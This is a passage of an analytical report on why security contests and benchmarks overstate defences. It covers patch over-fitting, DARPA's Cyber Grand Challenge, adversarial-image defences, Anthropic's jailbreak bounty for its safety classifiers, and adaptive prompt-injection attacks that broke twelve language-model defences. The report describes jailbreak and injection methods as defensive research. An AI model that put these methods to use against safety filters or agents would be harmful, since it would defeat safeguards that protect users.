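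Five minutes is also a short time to search. Zhang and colleagues ran conventional fuzzing in runs of up to six hours, with 16 processor cores for each fuzzing target, and found only 34 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities. In Java programs, they found 4 of 23. Finding a variant of a known exploit should be easier than finding a new flaw, but fuzzing will probably still miss many variants. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) warns that a patch can pass exploit, functional and fuzzing tests while the flaw remains reachable by another path. Fuzzing that looks only for crashes will also miss errors that don't cause one, such as a picture with the wrong colours.

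Longer checks also leave less time for repair. Team Atlanta's system allowed 30 minutes for each vulnerability, and for one Wireshark flaw, building the program took most of that time. MultiRetrieval could fix the same flaw when it had more time.

Le and colleagues propose a less laborious way to catch patches that change how a program behaves. When developers fix a flaw, they often add a test of how the repaired code should behave, and organisers can run that test on other people's patches. In one case, a function in the programming language PHP that lists the values between two endpoints crashed when one endpoint was a number and the other an empty list. The developers' patch stopped the crash and still let users combine a number with a digit stored as text. A more defensive patch also stopped the crash but rejected that legitimate combination. Both patches passed the exploit test and PHP's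 existing tests, but the more defensive one failed the developers' new test.

Le and colleagues ran developers' tests on patches for 112 past bugs in 84 projects. Newer language models stopped the exploit more often, but their pass rate on the developers' tests remained low and rose only marginally. This check works only where developers have written tests, and a sound patch may fail a strict test because it makes a different design choice.

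Expert review can catch both kinds of error, but it is slow. Zhang and colleagues spent about $120 in language-model fees to run Claude Code on the 63 vulnerabilities, but checking its patches took a person-week. In the 2026 test, Team Atlanta ran each combination only once because of the work of reviewing patches. DARPA's organisers could review about 200 patches by hand, but a benchmark that researchers rerun for every new model would need experts each time. Organisers with a small budget could review a random sample of each entrant's patches and publish the error rate beside the automatic score.

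Team Atlanta also had a language model choose among patches from several agents. The selected patches were usually at least as good as the best single agent's, and three candidates were generally enough. This method costs far less than expert review, but it fails when all the candidates are wrong.

### How benchmarks report success

Many benchmarks still count plausible patches as repairs. Kim and colleagues report that PatchIsland repaired 84 of 92 vulnerabilities in their own evaluation, where success meant stopping the exploit and passing the functional tests. *VulnRepairEval* (2025) counts a repair as successful if the original exploit no longer works. This tests security better than functional tests alone, which may not include an attack, but it does not test other routes to the flaw.

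*The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which the exploit must work again once the researchers remove the patch, confirming that the patch stopped it. All 23 patches passed, but the researchers caution that the result does not measure general correctness. *PatchEval* (2025) uses both security and functional tests, and the best method it covers succeeded on only 23.0% of vulnerabilities. The two studies used different flaws and repair systems, so the gap between 100% and 23% does not measure over-fitting. Readers also need to know which checks each benchmark used before comparing such success rates.

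A patch that only blocks an exploit may still be useful. Hu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Automated Vulnerability Repair*, found that some tools add a condition that stops the program from reaching the vulnerable code. They do not count such patches as valid repairs, but suggest using them as temporary protection, since developers can often correct them with small changes. Le and colleagues argue that a patch which stops the exploit but breaks part of a feature is worse than no patch, because it gives false assurance and hides the flaw. Whether a patch of this kind helps or harms depends largely on whether a developer goes on to repair the flaw. It can protect users in the meantime, but if an automatic system closes the bug report as soon as the exploit fails, the developer no longer has a reason to look again.

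## Rules that limit the attacker

In a patching contest, a patch faces only the exploits that the rules allow. Other contests also restrict attackers, and a restriction raises a defence's score whenever it excludes an attack that would have succeeded. Organisers may limit attackers' time or information, the parts of the system they can reach, or how far they can change an input. They may also set a demanding standard for what counts as a successful attack. A small prize can have a similar effect, because skilled attackers may not bother to enter.

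### Time, information and prizes

In the 1990s, companies often offered money to anyone who could break their encryption or get past their firewall. If nobody claimed the prize, the companies presented this as evidence that the product was secure. In his cryptography newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*, Schneier (1998) called contests "a terrible way to demonstrate security".

One of Schneier's objections was that attackers received too little information. Many contests supplied only an encrypted file and kept the cipher's design secret. The designers of a cipher called FEAL ran such a contest in the mid-1980s, and nobody won. Researchers have since broken FEAL by several methods. Schneier also lists six secret designs that people broke within months of learning how they worked, although some had been in wide use for years.

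He also objected that nobody knows how much work an unclaimed prize represents. If ten people spend 100 hours each, they may have done 1,000 hours of analysis, or they may all have tried the same things. Suppose skilled attackers find a product's flaw, on average, once in every 2,000 hours of independent work. The chance that they miss it in 1,000 hours is e^(−0.5), or 61%. If all ten follow the same path, they have done the equivalent of only 100 hours, and the chance rises to 95%.

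Prizes seldom pay for much more work than this. At $125 an hour, Schneier's conservative rate for a competent analyst, a $10,000 prize covers 80 hours if the analyst is certain to win, but only 16 if the chance of winning is one in five. Schneier thought that $1 million would begin to attract serious interest, but most companies could not afford it. He added that good analysts would rather do paid work or study systems they can publish on.

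Schneier accepted a few contests as fair. His own team offered $10,000 for the best criticism of its cipher, Twofish. The team published the full design and did not define what counted as a win, so an entrant could win the prize for finding a partial weakness. Such a contest can produce useful results even if nobody breaks the cipher.

His argument applies mainly to contests that nobody wins. When attackers succeed despite tight restrictions, that is strong evidence against the defence, because attackers outside the contest will usually have more time and information. Attackers succeeded under such restrictions in a music-industry contest two years later.

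### The music industry's watermark challenge

The Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI) was a consortium of companies that wanted to prevent music piracy. From 15 September to 8 October 2000, it invited the public to break six technologies. Four were watermarks, slight changes to a recording that carry information and are meant to be inaudible. For each watermark, entrants received one song with and without the mark, and a second song with the mark. They had to make the second song's watermark undetectable without changing how the song sounded. They used an online checker to find out whether they had succeeded.

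Craver, McGregor and colleagues argue in *Reading Between the Lines* that entrants had less information than a music pirate would have. SDMI did not explain how the watermarks worked or give entrants the software that inserted and detected them. Its terms also allowed entrants to use the music only during the three-week contest, which left some of the researchers' work unfinished. A pirate would presumably have ignored those terms.

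The researchers still defeated all four watermarks, according to SDMI's checker, though there was some dispute about whether their changes had damaged the sound too much. Both of their attacks on one watermark passed a later SDMI listening test, and the researchers were confident they could improve their other attacks if they had more watermarked music to study. Even allowing for possible damage to the sound, the watermarks did badly in a contest whose rules favoured them.

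The two remaining technologies were meant to stop people from compiling songs from different albums on one disc. The checker for one of them rejected even SDMI's own valid examples as "invalid", and SDMI never repaired it. SDMI supplied no music for the other, so Craver and colleagues saw no way to begin a proper analysis. A failure to break either technology would have shown almost nothing about its security.

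The contest's goal also excluded a plausible attack on the watermarks. SDMI apparently wanted players to reject compressed songs, which they would recognise by damage to a fragile part of the watermark. A pirate could repair that part and leave the rest in place, but the contest's checker accepted only songs with no detectable watermark. A watermark that nobody could remove might therefore have passed the contest and still failed to stop players from accepting pirated songs.

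To share the small prize payment, successful entrants also had to sign an agreement not to discuss their findings. The researchers declined the money so that they could publish. Stereophile's *SDMI Applies Legal Pressure to Suppress Hacks* reports that in April 2001, SDMI's lawyer warned them that disclosing their findings could expose them to legal action. At a workshop that month, Felten (2001), one of the researchers, announced that they had withdrawn their paper. Craver and colleagues published it at a security conference later that year. If every successful entrant had accepted the payment, the public would have had to rely on SDMI's account of the results.

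### A simplified system to attack

DARPA's 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, the predecessor of the AI Cyber Challenge, restricted the attack surface. In the final, seven automatic systems received the same flawed programs. Each had to patch its own copies and exploit those of the other six. The contest lasted about nine hours and 96 rounds, according to Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*.

The programs ran on DECREE, an operating system built for the contest. *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017) explains that DECREE had no file storage and offered only seven system calls, which are requests a program can make to the operating system. Ordinary operating systems offer hundreds. An attacker therefore could not, for example, tamper with stored files. Teams also had to send their exploits and patches to the organisers, who ran them.

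These rules let the organisers run every attack under controlled conditions, without giving any team access to another's computers. The simple operating system also let teams concentrate on analysing programs. Many members of Shellphish thought this simplicity did more than anything else to make the contest possible with the technology of the time.

But success on DECREE did not mean that a system could protect ordinary software. Shellphish's system came third, and the team described it as a research prototype that could handle Linux programs only if they used very few system calls. DARPA made the suitably narrow claim that the contest had provided a "proof of principle".

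### Defences built around the definition of an exploit

The contest also had to define a successful exploit, and some teams designed their defences to fit the definition. In the qualifying round, any crash counted as an exploit. At least one team that reached the final found the instruction at which a program crashed and replaced it with a command to exit. The program still stopped on the attacker's input, but the team earned points for defence because an exit didn't count as a crash. Exiting is safer than letting an attacker take control, but an attacker could still use the flaw to shut the program down.

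Shellphish used a more careful version of this method, which checked whether an instruction was about to crash the program and exited only if it was. The team also had a tool that added thousands of unused bytes to a program's working memory, on the assumption that no test exploit would overrun its space by that much. The organisers tested patches only with exploits prepared for the original programs, so nobody could adapt an exploit to the new layout. Shellphish itself called such methods "security through obscurity".

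For the final, DARPA replaced the crash test with two forms of exploit that were harder to achieve:

- The attacker makes the program crash while controlling at least 20 bits of the address of its next instruction and at least 20 bits of another value in the processor.
- The attacker obtains four consecutive bytes from a secret page of the program's memory.

Shellphish built guards against both forms of exploit. One prevented a program from sending out any four consecutive bytes of the secret page. This blocked the second form, but it did not protect data elsewhere in memory, which a real attacker might want. Another guard tested an address before the program jumped to it. If the address was invalid, the program crashed before the attacker's chosen value could reach the place where the organisers would look for it, so the crash did not count as an exploit.

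Other parts of Shellphish's defence were less specific to the contest. The team scrambled the addresses that programs use to return from functions, and varied the position of data in memory. Both measures can also hinder attackers outside the contest. Shellphish does not report how many exploits each measure stopped, so its results can't show how much the guards built around DARPA's definitions contributed. The evidence from the qualifying round is clearer, since replacing a crash with an exit earned points only because of how the organisers had defined an exploit.

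Shellphish also added a backdoor to every program it patched so that it could attack any team that copied its work. Teams could download and use one another's patches. Shellphish designed the backdoor so that no rival could open it within the ten-second limit on an exploit. The organisers counted a program as secure in any round when no opponent exploited it, so the backdoor did not lower the score. A software company would have considered the same patch a serious breach of trust.

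DARPA published the patches partly so that opponents could look for weaknesses in them. But teams could add code to their patches to crash or slow a rival's analysis tools, and Shellphish did so. It considered other teams' patches too dangerous to analyse closely, and knew of no team that had taken the risk. Shellphish therefore built its exploits from the original programs and made only quick adjustments for simple patches. If other teams did the same, few patches faced an exploit designed to defeat them.

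### When doing nothing scored well

In each round, a team's score for one program was

availability × security × evaluation

Availability ran from 0 to 100 and fell if a patch broke the program or slowed it too much. Security was 2 if no opponent had exploited the program that round and 1 otherwise. Evaluation was 1 plus the share of opponents the team had exploited, so a team that exploited two of its six opponents scored 1.33.

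A team therefore earned 200 points a round, without any effort, for an intact program that nobody exploited, and still earned 100 for an exploited one. Installing a patch reduced availability to zero for one round. If the program was not yet under attack, the team lost 200 points, so the patch had to prevent two rounds of exploitation to make up the loss.

Shellphish expected attackers to exploit about 70% of the programs, so it decided to patch almost all of them. Opponents exploited only 12 of its 82 programs, the fewest for any team, but it lost about 17,000 points while installing patches. The team later estimated how it would have scored with other strategies.

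| Strategy | Points | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Patch almost everything (actual result) | 254,452 | 3rd |
| Attack but never patch | 267,065 | 2nd |
| Attack first, then patch | 271,506 | 1st |
| Neither attack nor patch | 255,678 | 3rd |

By one estimate, a team that connected its system and then did nothing would have come third. The estimate assumes that once an exploit had worked against any team, it would have worked against the idle team in every later round. It also assumes that the other teams would have behaved as they did in the contest. Shellphish notes that some teams may have held back exploits because every opponent had patched the flaw, though it doubts that this happened often.

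DARPA had reasons to penalise patches. Crude changes can easily break exploits, and without a penalty for side effects, teams would have had little reason to avoid them. The penalty exposed real faults. Shellphish patched 78 programs but had to withdraw its patches from ten because they broke the program and from seven because they made it too slow. But the final ranking combined the quality of a team's patches with its attacks and its judgement about when to patch, so readers could not use it to identify the best defence.

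The winning system, Mayhem, from the company ForAllSecure, scored 270,042 points. It was offline for most of the second half of the contest and had patched only ten programs. Its unpatched programs kept earning points whenever nobody exploited them.

### Mayhem against human teams

DARPA (2016) announced that Mayhem would be the first machine to enter the hacking contest at DEF CON, an annual security conference. It played against 14 of the best human teams. Legitimate Business Syndicate (2016), which ran the contest, used the Cyber Grand Challenge's format, including DECREE, the two forms of exploit, and the sharing of patches.

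Mayhem finished last with 72,047 points, according to the final results from Legitimate Business Syndicate (2016). The winning team, PPP, scored 113,555, and the team one place above Mayhem scored 73,368. The organisers added that Mayhem had overtaken human teams many times during the contest.

The DEF CON organisers kept the simplified operating system from DARPA's contest and changed mainly the opponents and the programs, so lifting restrictions does not explain why Mayhem did worse there. PPP's captain, who had also worked on the Cyber Grand Challenge, told Vamosi in *The Hacker Mind Podcast* that DARPA's contest had used roughly 100 programs, mostly of easy or medium difficulty, while DEF CON had used about a dozen at most, all very hard.

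The DEF CON system also swapped the sender and the receiver in its records of network traffic. Human teams could see the mistake and correct for it, but Mayhem could not interpret the records until one of its developers spent a night fixing the problem. The error made Mayhem look weaker than it was, and after the developer's help it was no longer competing entirely on its own.

The score again combined attack and defence, so Mayhem's last place doesn't show that its patches were bad. PPP's captain said on a podcast that his team and others sometimes copied Mayhem's patches, partly because they trusted the machine not to add a backdoor. ForAllSecure produced the podcast and had an interest in a favourable account, but rival teams' willingness to use the patches is some evidence that they worked.

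### Limits on how far an image may change

Contests on image classifiers usually limit how much an attacker may change each pixel. The 2017 contest described at the beginning of this report set the limit at no more than 16 steps out of 255. Every attacker works within the same limit. A program can check that an attack is legal, and the change is small enough that the photograph's original label should still be correct, so organisers can score millions of images without anyone looking at them.

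But the limit applies to changes in pixel values, which can differ greatly from the changes people notice. If a picture moves sideways by one pixel, it looks the same to a person, but the pixels along a sharp edge between black and white change by 255 steps, about 16 times the contest's highest limit. Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) point out in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* that a defence against small changes to every pixel does not protect against an attacker who rotates the image slightly.

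Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, questioned whether the limit describes real attackers. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign doesn't need to make a change that people can't see, because they could cover the sign or knock it down. In many settings, attackers can also choose their own starting image, or keep trying ordinary images until the classifier makes a mistake. Gilmer and colleagues wanted researchers to derive the rules from what a realistic attacker could do.

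Experiments support part of this objection. They include the tests by Kang and colleagues mentioned earlier, whose new attacks included patterns resembling fog and snow. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019), the same group tested 32 attacks of five types and found that training a model against one type did not always help with the others and sometimes made it more vulnerable to them.

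A result obtained under a pixel limit can still be sound. For example, other researchers can test the precise claim that a classifier labels 60% of images correctly whenever no pixel changes by more than eight steps. The claim becomes misleading only when someone presents it as evidence that the classifier is secure against attackers in general.

Brown and colleagues proposed a contest with no limit on how much attackers could change an image. Defenders would submit models that could answer "bird" or "bicycle", or decline to answer. Attackers would have the complete model and could submit any image. An attack would succeed if the model confidently named one of the two objects when all the human judges agreed that the image clearly showed the other. To prevent a model from always declining to answer, the organisers would require it to label at least 80% of a set of ordinary pictures correctly.

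The organisers removed the pixel limit, so they had to add other restrictions. They chose only two kinds of object because people can reliably tell them apart. People had to judge each attack, so the organisers planned to accept at most ten a day from each team, and to require teams without a published paper to ask permission to enter. They also planned a warm-up round with three fixed attacks to check that the task was feasible. They expected many defences in that round to overfit to those attacks and fail against others, sometimes without their developers intending it.

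### One jailbreak for every question

A demanding definition of a successful attack can make a defence look strong even when individual attacks get through. Anthropic used such a definition to test its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen users' messages to a language model and its replies. The company trained them on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the system and a bounty for breaking an early version of it.

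Participants received ten forbidden questions and could win up to $15,000. Full success required a universal jailbreak, a single method that made the model answer all ten in detail. Anthropic estimates that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours on the task over two months, and none of them found a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic concentrated on universal jailbreaks because it was mainly worried about people without scientific training who wanted to make a dangerous weapon. They would probably need help with many steps, so a method that worked reliably on every question would be far more useful to them than one lucky answer. The definition also gave participants a clear target and made their attempts easier to compare.

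But a defence can pass this test while giving away a lot of forbidden information. Suppose a jailbreak has an independent 80% chance of working on each question. Its chance of working on all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so it would usually fail to win the full prize, although it would produce eight answers on average. The defence would have failed against someone who needs only one missing fact.

The early version also refused many harmless requests and was expensive to run, so its record did not show that a practical system would be as hard to break. Anthropic's next version raised the refusal rate for ordinary users' requests by only 0.38 percentage points over the unprotected model and needed 23.7% more computation. In an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. This test counted individual prompts, so it recorded partial failures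 that the bounty's headline result left out.

In February 2025, Anthropic opened a week-long public demonstration with eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. It reports that 339 people took part and spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 conversations. Four participants passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000 in prizes. The universal jailbreak shows that the bounty's clean result could not be generalised to later tests of the same approach. It does not prove that the bounty's participants had overlooked the same weakness, because the bounty and the demonstration used different questions and conditions.

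*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a newer system that refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic. After more than 1,700 hours of attempts, no attack had made it answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model would. This claim is narrow but clear, because it includes both the attackers' effort and the definition of success. To judge the risk from someone who needs only one or two answers, a reader would also need to know how many questions the system answered under the best attacks.

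## Fixed attacks and attacks adapted to the defence

Participants in Anthropic's tests could send a message, see how the system reacted and adjust the next one. Attackers in many earlier contests could not do this, because organisers or entrants finalised the attacks before anyone could examine the finished defences.

The order matters because whoever moves second can respond to the other side's choice. Suppose there are two attacks and two defences. Defence X stops only the first attack, and defence Y stops only the second. A defender who knows which attack is coming can pick the defence that stops it and score 100%. If the attacker instead knows which defence is in place, the attacker can pick the attack that gets through, and the defender scores zero. More generally, if *s(d, a)* is the share of attempts that defence *d* stops when it faces attack *a*, then

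max over *d* of [min over *a* of *s(d, a)*] ≤ min over *a* of [max over *d* of *s(d, a)*]

The left side is the best score a defender can guarantee when it moves first, and the right side is the score when the attacker has to move first.

A benchmark with published attacks lets the defender move second, so the defence needs to beat only those attacks. Outside a contest, the defender usually moves first, because a company has to release a product before anyone can attack it. The company can update the product later, but attackers can study each update.

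### The strongest attack on each input

An attacker who has a copy of the defence can also use a different attack on each input. The table shows a classifier's answers on five images after each of three attacks.

| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C | Attacker picks the best attack for each image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong | Right | Right | Wrong |
| 2 | Wrong | Right | Right | Wrong |
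| 3 | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| 4 | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| 5 | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Accuracy | 60% | 80% | 80% | 20% |

The classifier's average accuracy over the three attacks is 73%. Its accuracy against attack A, the strongest single attack, is 60%. If an attacker tries all three attacks on every image, the classifier's accuracy falls to 20%.

The per-image figure cannot be higher than the figure for the strongest single attack, because every image on which that attack succeeds also counts as wrong in the last column. The two are equal only if the other attacks succeed on no additional images. The measure assumes that the attacker can tell which attempts work, which is reasonable for an attacker who has a copy of the defence or can query it freely.

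Organisers who run every attack on every image already have the data to calculate per-image accuracy. The winner of the 2017 contest on altered photographs averaged 95.3%, but its worst-case score was 11.8%, so its per-image accuracy was at most 11.8%. The highest worst-case score of any entry was 53.6%, so no entry's per-image accuracy can have been higher than that.

### The winner of the 2017 contest

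Attackers in that contest could not study the final defences, and their programs could not send the defences test images. Attacks and defences had the same deadline, 1 October, after three optional development rounds. An attacker's best approach was to alter each photograph so that it fooled several known classifiers at once, and hope that it would fool unknown ones too. The winning attack used eight classifiers this way and, according to Kurakin and colleagues, fooled the defences 78% of the time on average.

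The team behind that attack, TSAIL, also won the defence track. Its defence placed a second neural network in front of the classifier to clean up each image. The team trained this network on 20,000 ordinary photographs altered with standard attacks on many classifiers. The network learned to estimate the alteration and subtract it, so that the classifier responded to the cleaned image much as it did to the original. The attacks used in training were similar to those that rivals were likely to enter.

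Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested the method after the team had published its code and trained models. They assumed a white-box attacker, meaning one with full access to the defence. They attacked the cleaning network and the classifier as a single system, using projected gradient descent. This standard method repeatedly makes small changes to the pixels in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, while keeping the total change within a fixed limit.

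Accuracy fell to 0%, although no pixel changed by more than 4 steps out of 255, the smallest of the contest's four limits. The attack could also make the classifier give a randomly chosen wrong label every time. Athalye and Carlini used the standard method without modifying it.

Athalye and Carlini tested the published version, which may have differed from the contest entry. Their result is also compatible with the contest score, because the two tests gave attackers different information. The two sides disagreed about which test mattered. The team had acknowledged that the "white-box" attacks in its own paper were "oblivious", meaning that the attacker does not know a defence is in place. Athalye and Carlini replied that security against such attackers is not useful, since any serious attacker would consider that there might be a defence. They thought that attackers should know what kind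 of defence they face, even in a test that keeps its exact parameters secret.

Kurakin and colleagues view the winning approach more favourably. They accept that defences which clean up images fail against attackers who know about them, but cite the contest as evidence that such a defence can work in practice when attackers lack access to it. The average score supports this claim, but the 11.8% result counts against it, because an attacker who had never seen the finished defence still beat it on 88% of the images.

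### Attacks that fail for the wrong reason

Full access does not guarantee a strong attack. Projected gradient descent relies on the gradient, which shows how changing each pixel slightly would affect the classifier's error. A defence can make the gradient useless, so that this standard method can no longer find the altered images that fool the classifier, even though they still exist.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a machine-learning conference. All nine claimed to withstand white-box attackers, but seven relied on hiding the gradient in one of the following ways:

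- The defence included a step, such as a sudden jump in values, that had no usable gradient. The researchers replaced that step with a smooth approximation when they calculated the gradient, and kept the real step when they ran the classifier.
- The defence changed the image or the classifier at random, so each calculation gave a different gradient. The researchers averaged over many random draws.
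- The defence passed the image through such a long chain of calculations that the gradient shrank to almost nothing or became enormous. The researchers rewrote the problem to avoid differentiating through the whole chain.

Six of the seven defences failed completely, with accuracy between 0% and 9%. The seventh failed partly and kept 55%.

One of the two remaining defences held up better. It used adversarial training, which generates new altered images throughout training and teaches the classifier to label them correctly. It kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when each pixel could change by about 8 steps, and the attacks did not contradict its developers' claims. It may have held up better because it was trained on attacks adapted to it, since each new batch of altered images targeted the classifier as it was at that point in training.

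Athalye and colleagues also list signs that an attack is failing because of a hidden gradient. An attack with no limit on its changes to the input should always succeed, and raising the limit should raise the success rate. An attacker with full access to the model should do at least as well as one without it. Random changes should not find errors that a gradient-based attack misses. If a test breaks any of these rules, a low success rate probably reflects a faulty attack. Contest organisers can run these checks with little effort before they publish a score.

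Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose thirteen recent defences from leading conferences, almost all of which had reported adaptive tests, and circumvented every one. Their attacks reduced the accuracy of most of the thirteen to that of a comparable classifier without the defence, so these defences added no robustness.

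The original tests often reused an adaptive attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without changing it to suit the new one. Other tests optimised the wrong quantity, so even a perfect search would not have led to a wrong label. The successful attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers and used only known techniques. One of the defences, k-Winners Take All, deliberately hid its gradient by keeping only the largest values in each layer and setting the rest to zero.

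Tramèr and colleagues contacted the developers of all thirteen defences before submitting their paper. Twelve teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the thirteenth did not reply. The researchers chose the defences to illustrate different ideas rather than at random, but they did not leave out any that withstood their attacks.

### Standard attack suites

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences. That is a problem for contests, which need to test dozens of entries on equal terms.

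Standard attack suites are a partial solution. AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, runs four attacks that need no tuning by hand. Three use the gradient, and the fourth uses only the classifier's outputs, which helps expose defences that hide the gradient. The suite reports the stricter per-image figure, counting an image as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. Each attack adjusts to the classifier as it searches, which makes the suite much harder to beat than a fixed set of altered images.

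But the search methods are fixed and public. A developer can run the suite many times while designing a defence and keep each change that improves the result, as Kaggle entrants do with a public leaderboard. Some of these changes will make the classifier more robust, while others may only make its errors harder for these four methods to find. A developer cannot tell the two apart from the score alone. A poor score on a standard suite is therefore strong evidence against a defence, but a defence that scores well is still worth testing with an attack designed for it.

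### The 2025 test of language-model defences

Defences for language models seem to have repeated this history. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported that most researchers tested these defences on published lists of attacks or with general-purpose search methods that used little computation. The team tried to break twelve defences of four kinds.

| How the defence works | Defences | Result of the adaptive attack |
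|---|---|---|
| Adds instructions or markers to the text the model reads | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Over 95% success on the first two, 98% on RPO |
| Trains the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, 100% and 96% success |
| Uses a separate filter to detect attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | About 90% success or more on the first three, 71% on PIGuard |
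| Runs a hidden check that the attacker is not supposed to know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's chosen task for Data Sentinel, 95% success on MELON |

The researchers used four kinds of attacker. The first followed gradients, but they used it only on RPO and generally advise against gradient methods, which are still unreliable for language models. The second was a language model trained by reinforcement learning, which made it more likely to produce attacks like those that had succeeded. It was given a description of each defence's method and made five attempts in each of 32 sessions per case. The third was a search program in which one language model proposed attacks, another graded them, and the best became the starting point for the next proposals. It could query the defended system up to 800 times per case. The fourth kind of attacker was human.

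The online competition for human attackers had 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. More than 500 participants tried to plant an instruction that would make an agent carry out a task for the attacker, and they could watch the agent's reasoning and actions. They did not know which defence, if any, they faced.

The researchers compared the people with the search program on 29 combinations of task, model and defence. For each combination, at least one person succeeded, while the program succeeded on 69% of the combinations. Much of the people's advantage came from how many of them there were. Three people attempted all 29, and the best succeeded on 75%, while the other two did worse than the program. The researchers also ran the program only once per combination, and several runs might have found more attacks. A contest with a handful of human attackers may therefore test a defence no more severely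 than a good automated search does.

### What the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks means

The best-known result concerns Spotlighting, which separates trusted from untrusted text with special markers, and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request. Nasr and colleagues report that fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. Their results for four models show that both rates depend heavily on the underlying model. Each cell below gives the fixed attack's success rate, then the adaptive search's.

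| Model | No defence | Spotlighting | Prompt Sandwiching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% → 100% | 28% → 99% | 21% → 95% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% → 75% | 0% → 47% | 0% → 69% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% → 100% | 28% → 99% | 25% → 100% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% → 96% | 1% → 99% | 4% → 99% |

The 1% comes from Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama that its developers had already trained to resist prompt injection. The fixed attack succeeded on that model only 5% of the time even without Spotlighting. On Gemini and ordinary Llama, the fixed attack beat the two defences in 21% to 28% of cases, so even this weak test would have shown that both defences let attacks through.

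GPT-5 Mini is the exception to the 95%. The fixed attack never worked on it, even without a defence, so any defence would have had a perfect score. The adaptive search succeeded 75% of the time on the undefended model and 47% of the time with Spotlighting, so Spotlighting may have provided real protection, at least against this search. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would raise the success rate on this model too, but they did not test this.

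The comparison also changes the number of attempts, not just the order of moves. The fixed attack was a single template from AgentDojo, while the search could make hundreds of attempts on each case. Even without adaptation, repetition can make success much more likely. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 800 attempts would succeed at least once 99.97% of the time. Repetition probably does not explain the whole gap, because the successful searches against Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign took a median of 37 queries. At 1% per attempt, 37 attempts would succeed at least once only 31% of the time. To measure the effect of adaptation alone, researchers would need to compare the search with 800 varied attempts that ignore the system's responses.

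The results for MELON come closer to showing how much knowing the defence helps an attacker. MELON runs the agent twice, once with the user's request and once with a harmless request to summarise, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same action both times. On Llama, a search for attacks succeeded 76% of the time without information about how MELON worked and 95% of the time with it. Secrecy therefore prevented some attacks, but the search could still defeat MELON in most cases by trial and error.

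The test has other limits. The search used 80 cases from three of AgentDojo's four groups of tasks. When attacking filters, the attacker saw the filter's confidence score after each attempt, but a company could hide that score. The researchers chose the attack most likely to work on each defence and often used different benchmarks, so the results cannot be used to rank the twelve defences.

PIGuard resisted the search better than the other filters, but it also interfered with normal tasks. On Gemini, the share of these tasks that the agent completed fell from 74% to 39%. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would keep its advantage if its developers adjusted it to raise fewer false alarms.

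The test also left out a fifth kind of defence, called "plan-then-execute", which is designed for agents. The agent decides on its actions before it reads any untrusted text, so a planted instruction cannot add a new one. Nasr and colleagues skipped these defences because the attacks were bound to fail in most of the selected cases. They add that such defences suit only some tasks and make agents noticeably less useful. Several of the researchers had also helped to design one of the excluded defences, CaMeL. The exclusion is reasonable, since the outcome was largely known in advance, but it means that the paper does not show that every kind of defence fails. The twelve defences that failed all relied on a model or filter to recognise or resist an attack.

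Sander Schulhoff was among the researchers who broke Prompt Sandwiching, and the paper cites his own 2024 description as the source of that defence.

### AI agents as adaptive attackers

Adaptive testing would be easier to include in contests if AI agents could do the work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how well agents could do it in early 2025. The agents were given the code for 51 image-classifier defences from research papers and 24 simplified versions written for teaching. A defence counted as broken if an agent cut the classifier's accuracy to less than half its normal level.

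The best agent on the research code, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51 defences, or 21%. An agent using the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 teaching versions, or 75%. Most failures on the research code came before the attack stage. The Claude 3.7 agent got only 31 of the 51 defences running in a usable form and obtained a usable gradient for 22. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an obsolete version of the TensorFlow software library. A defence could therefore have survived because its code was old or untidy. Models have since improved greatly at programming, so these figures are a baseline for 2025 and a poor guide to current agents.

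A year later, *Claudini* (2026) reported much stronger results on a different task. The researchers gave agents a library of more than 30 published attack algorithms and asked them to write better ones. Each agent read the earlier results, wrote a new algorithm, ran it with a fixed amount of computing power, and used the result to plan the next version. The researchers then tested the algorithms on cases the agents had not seen.

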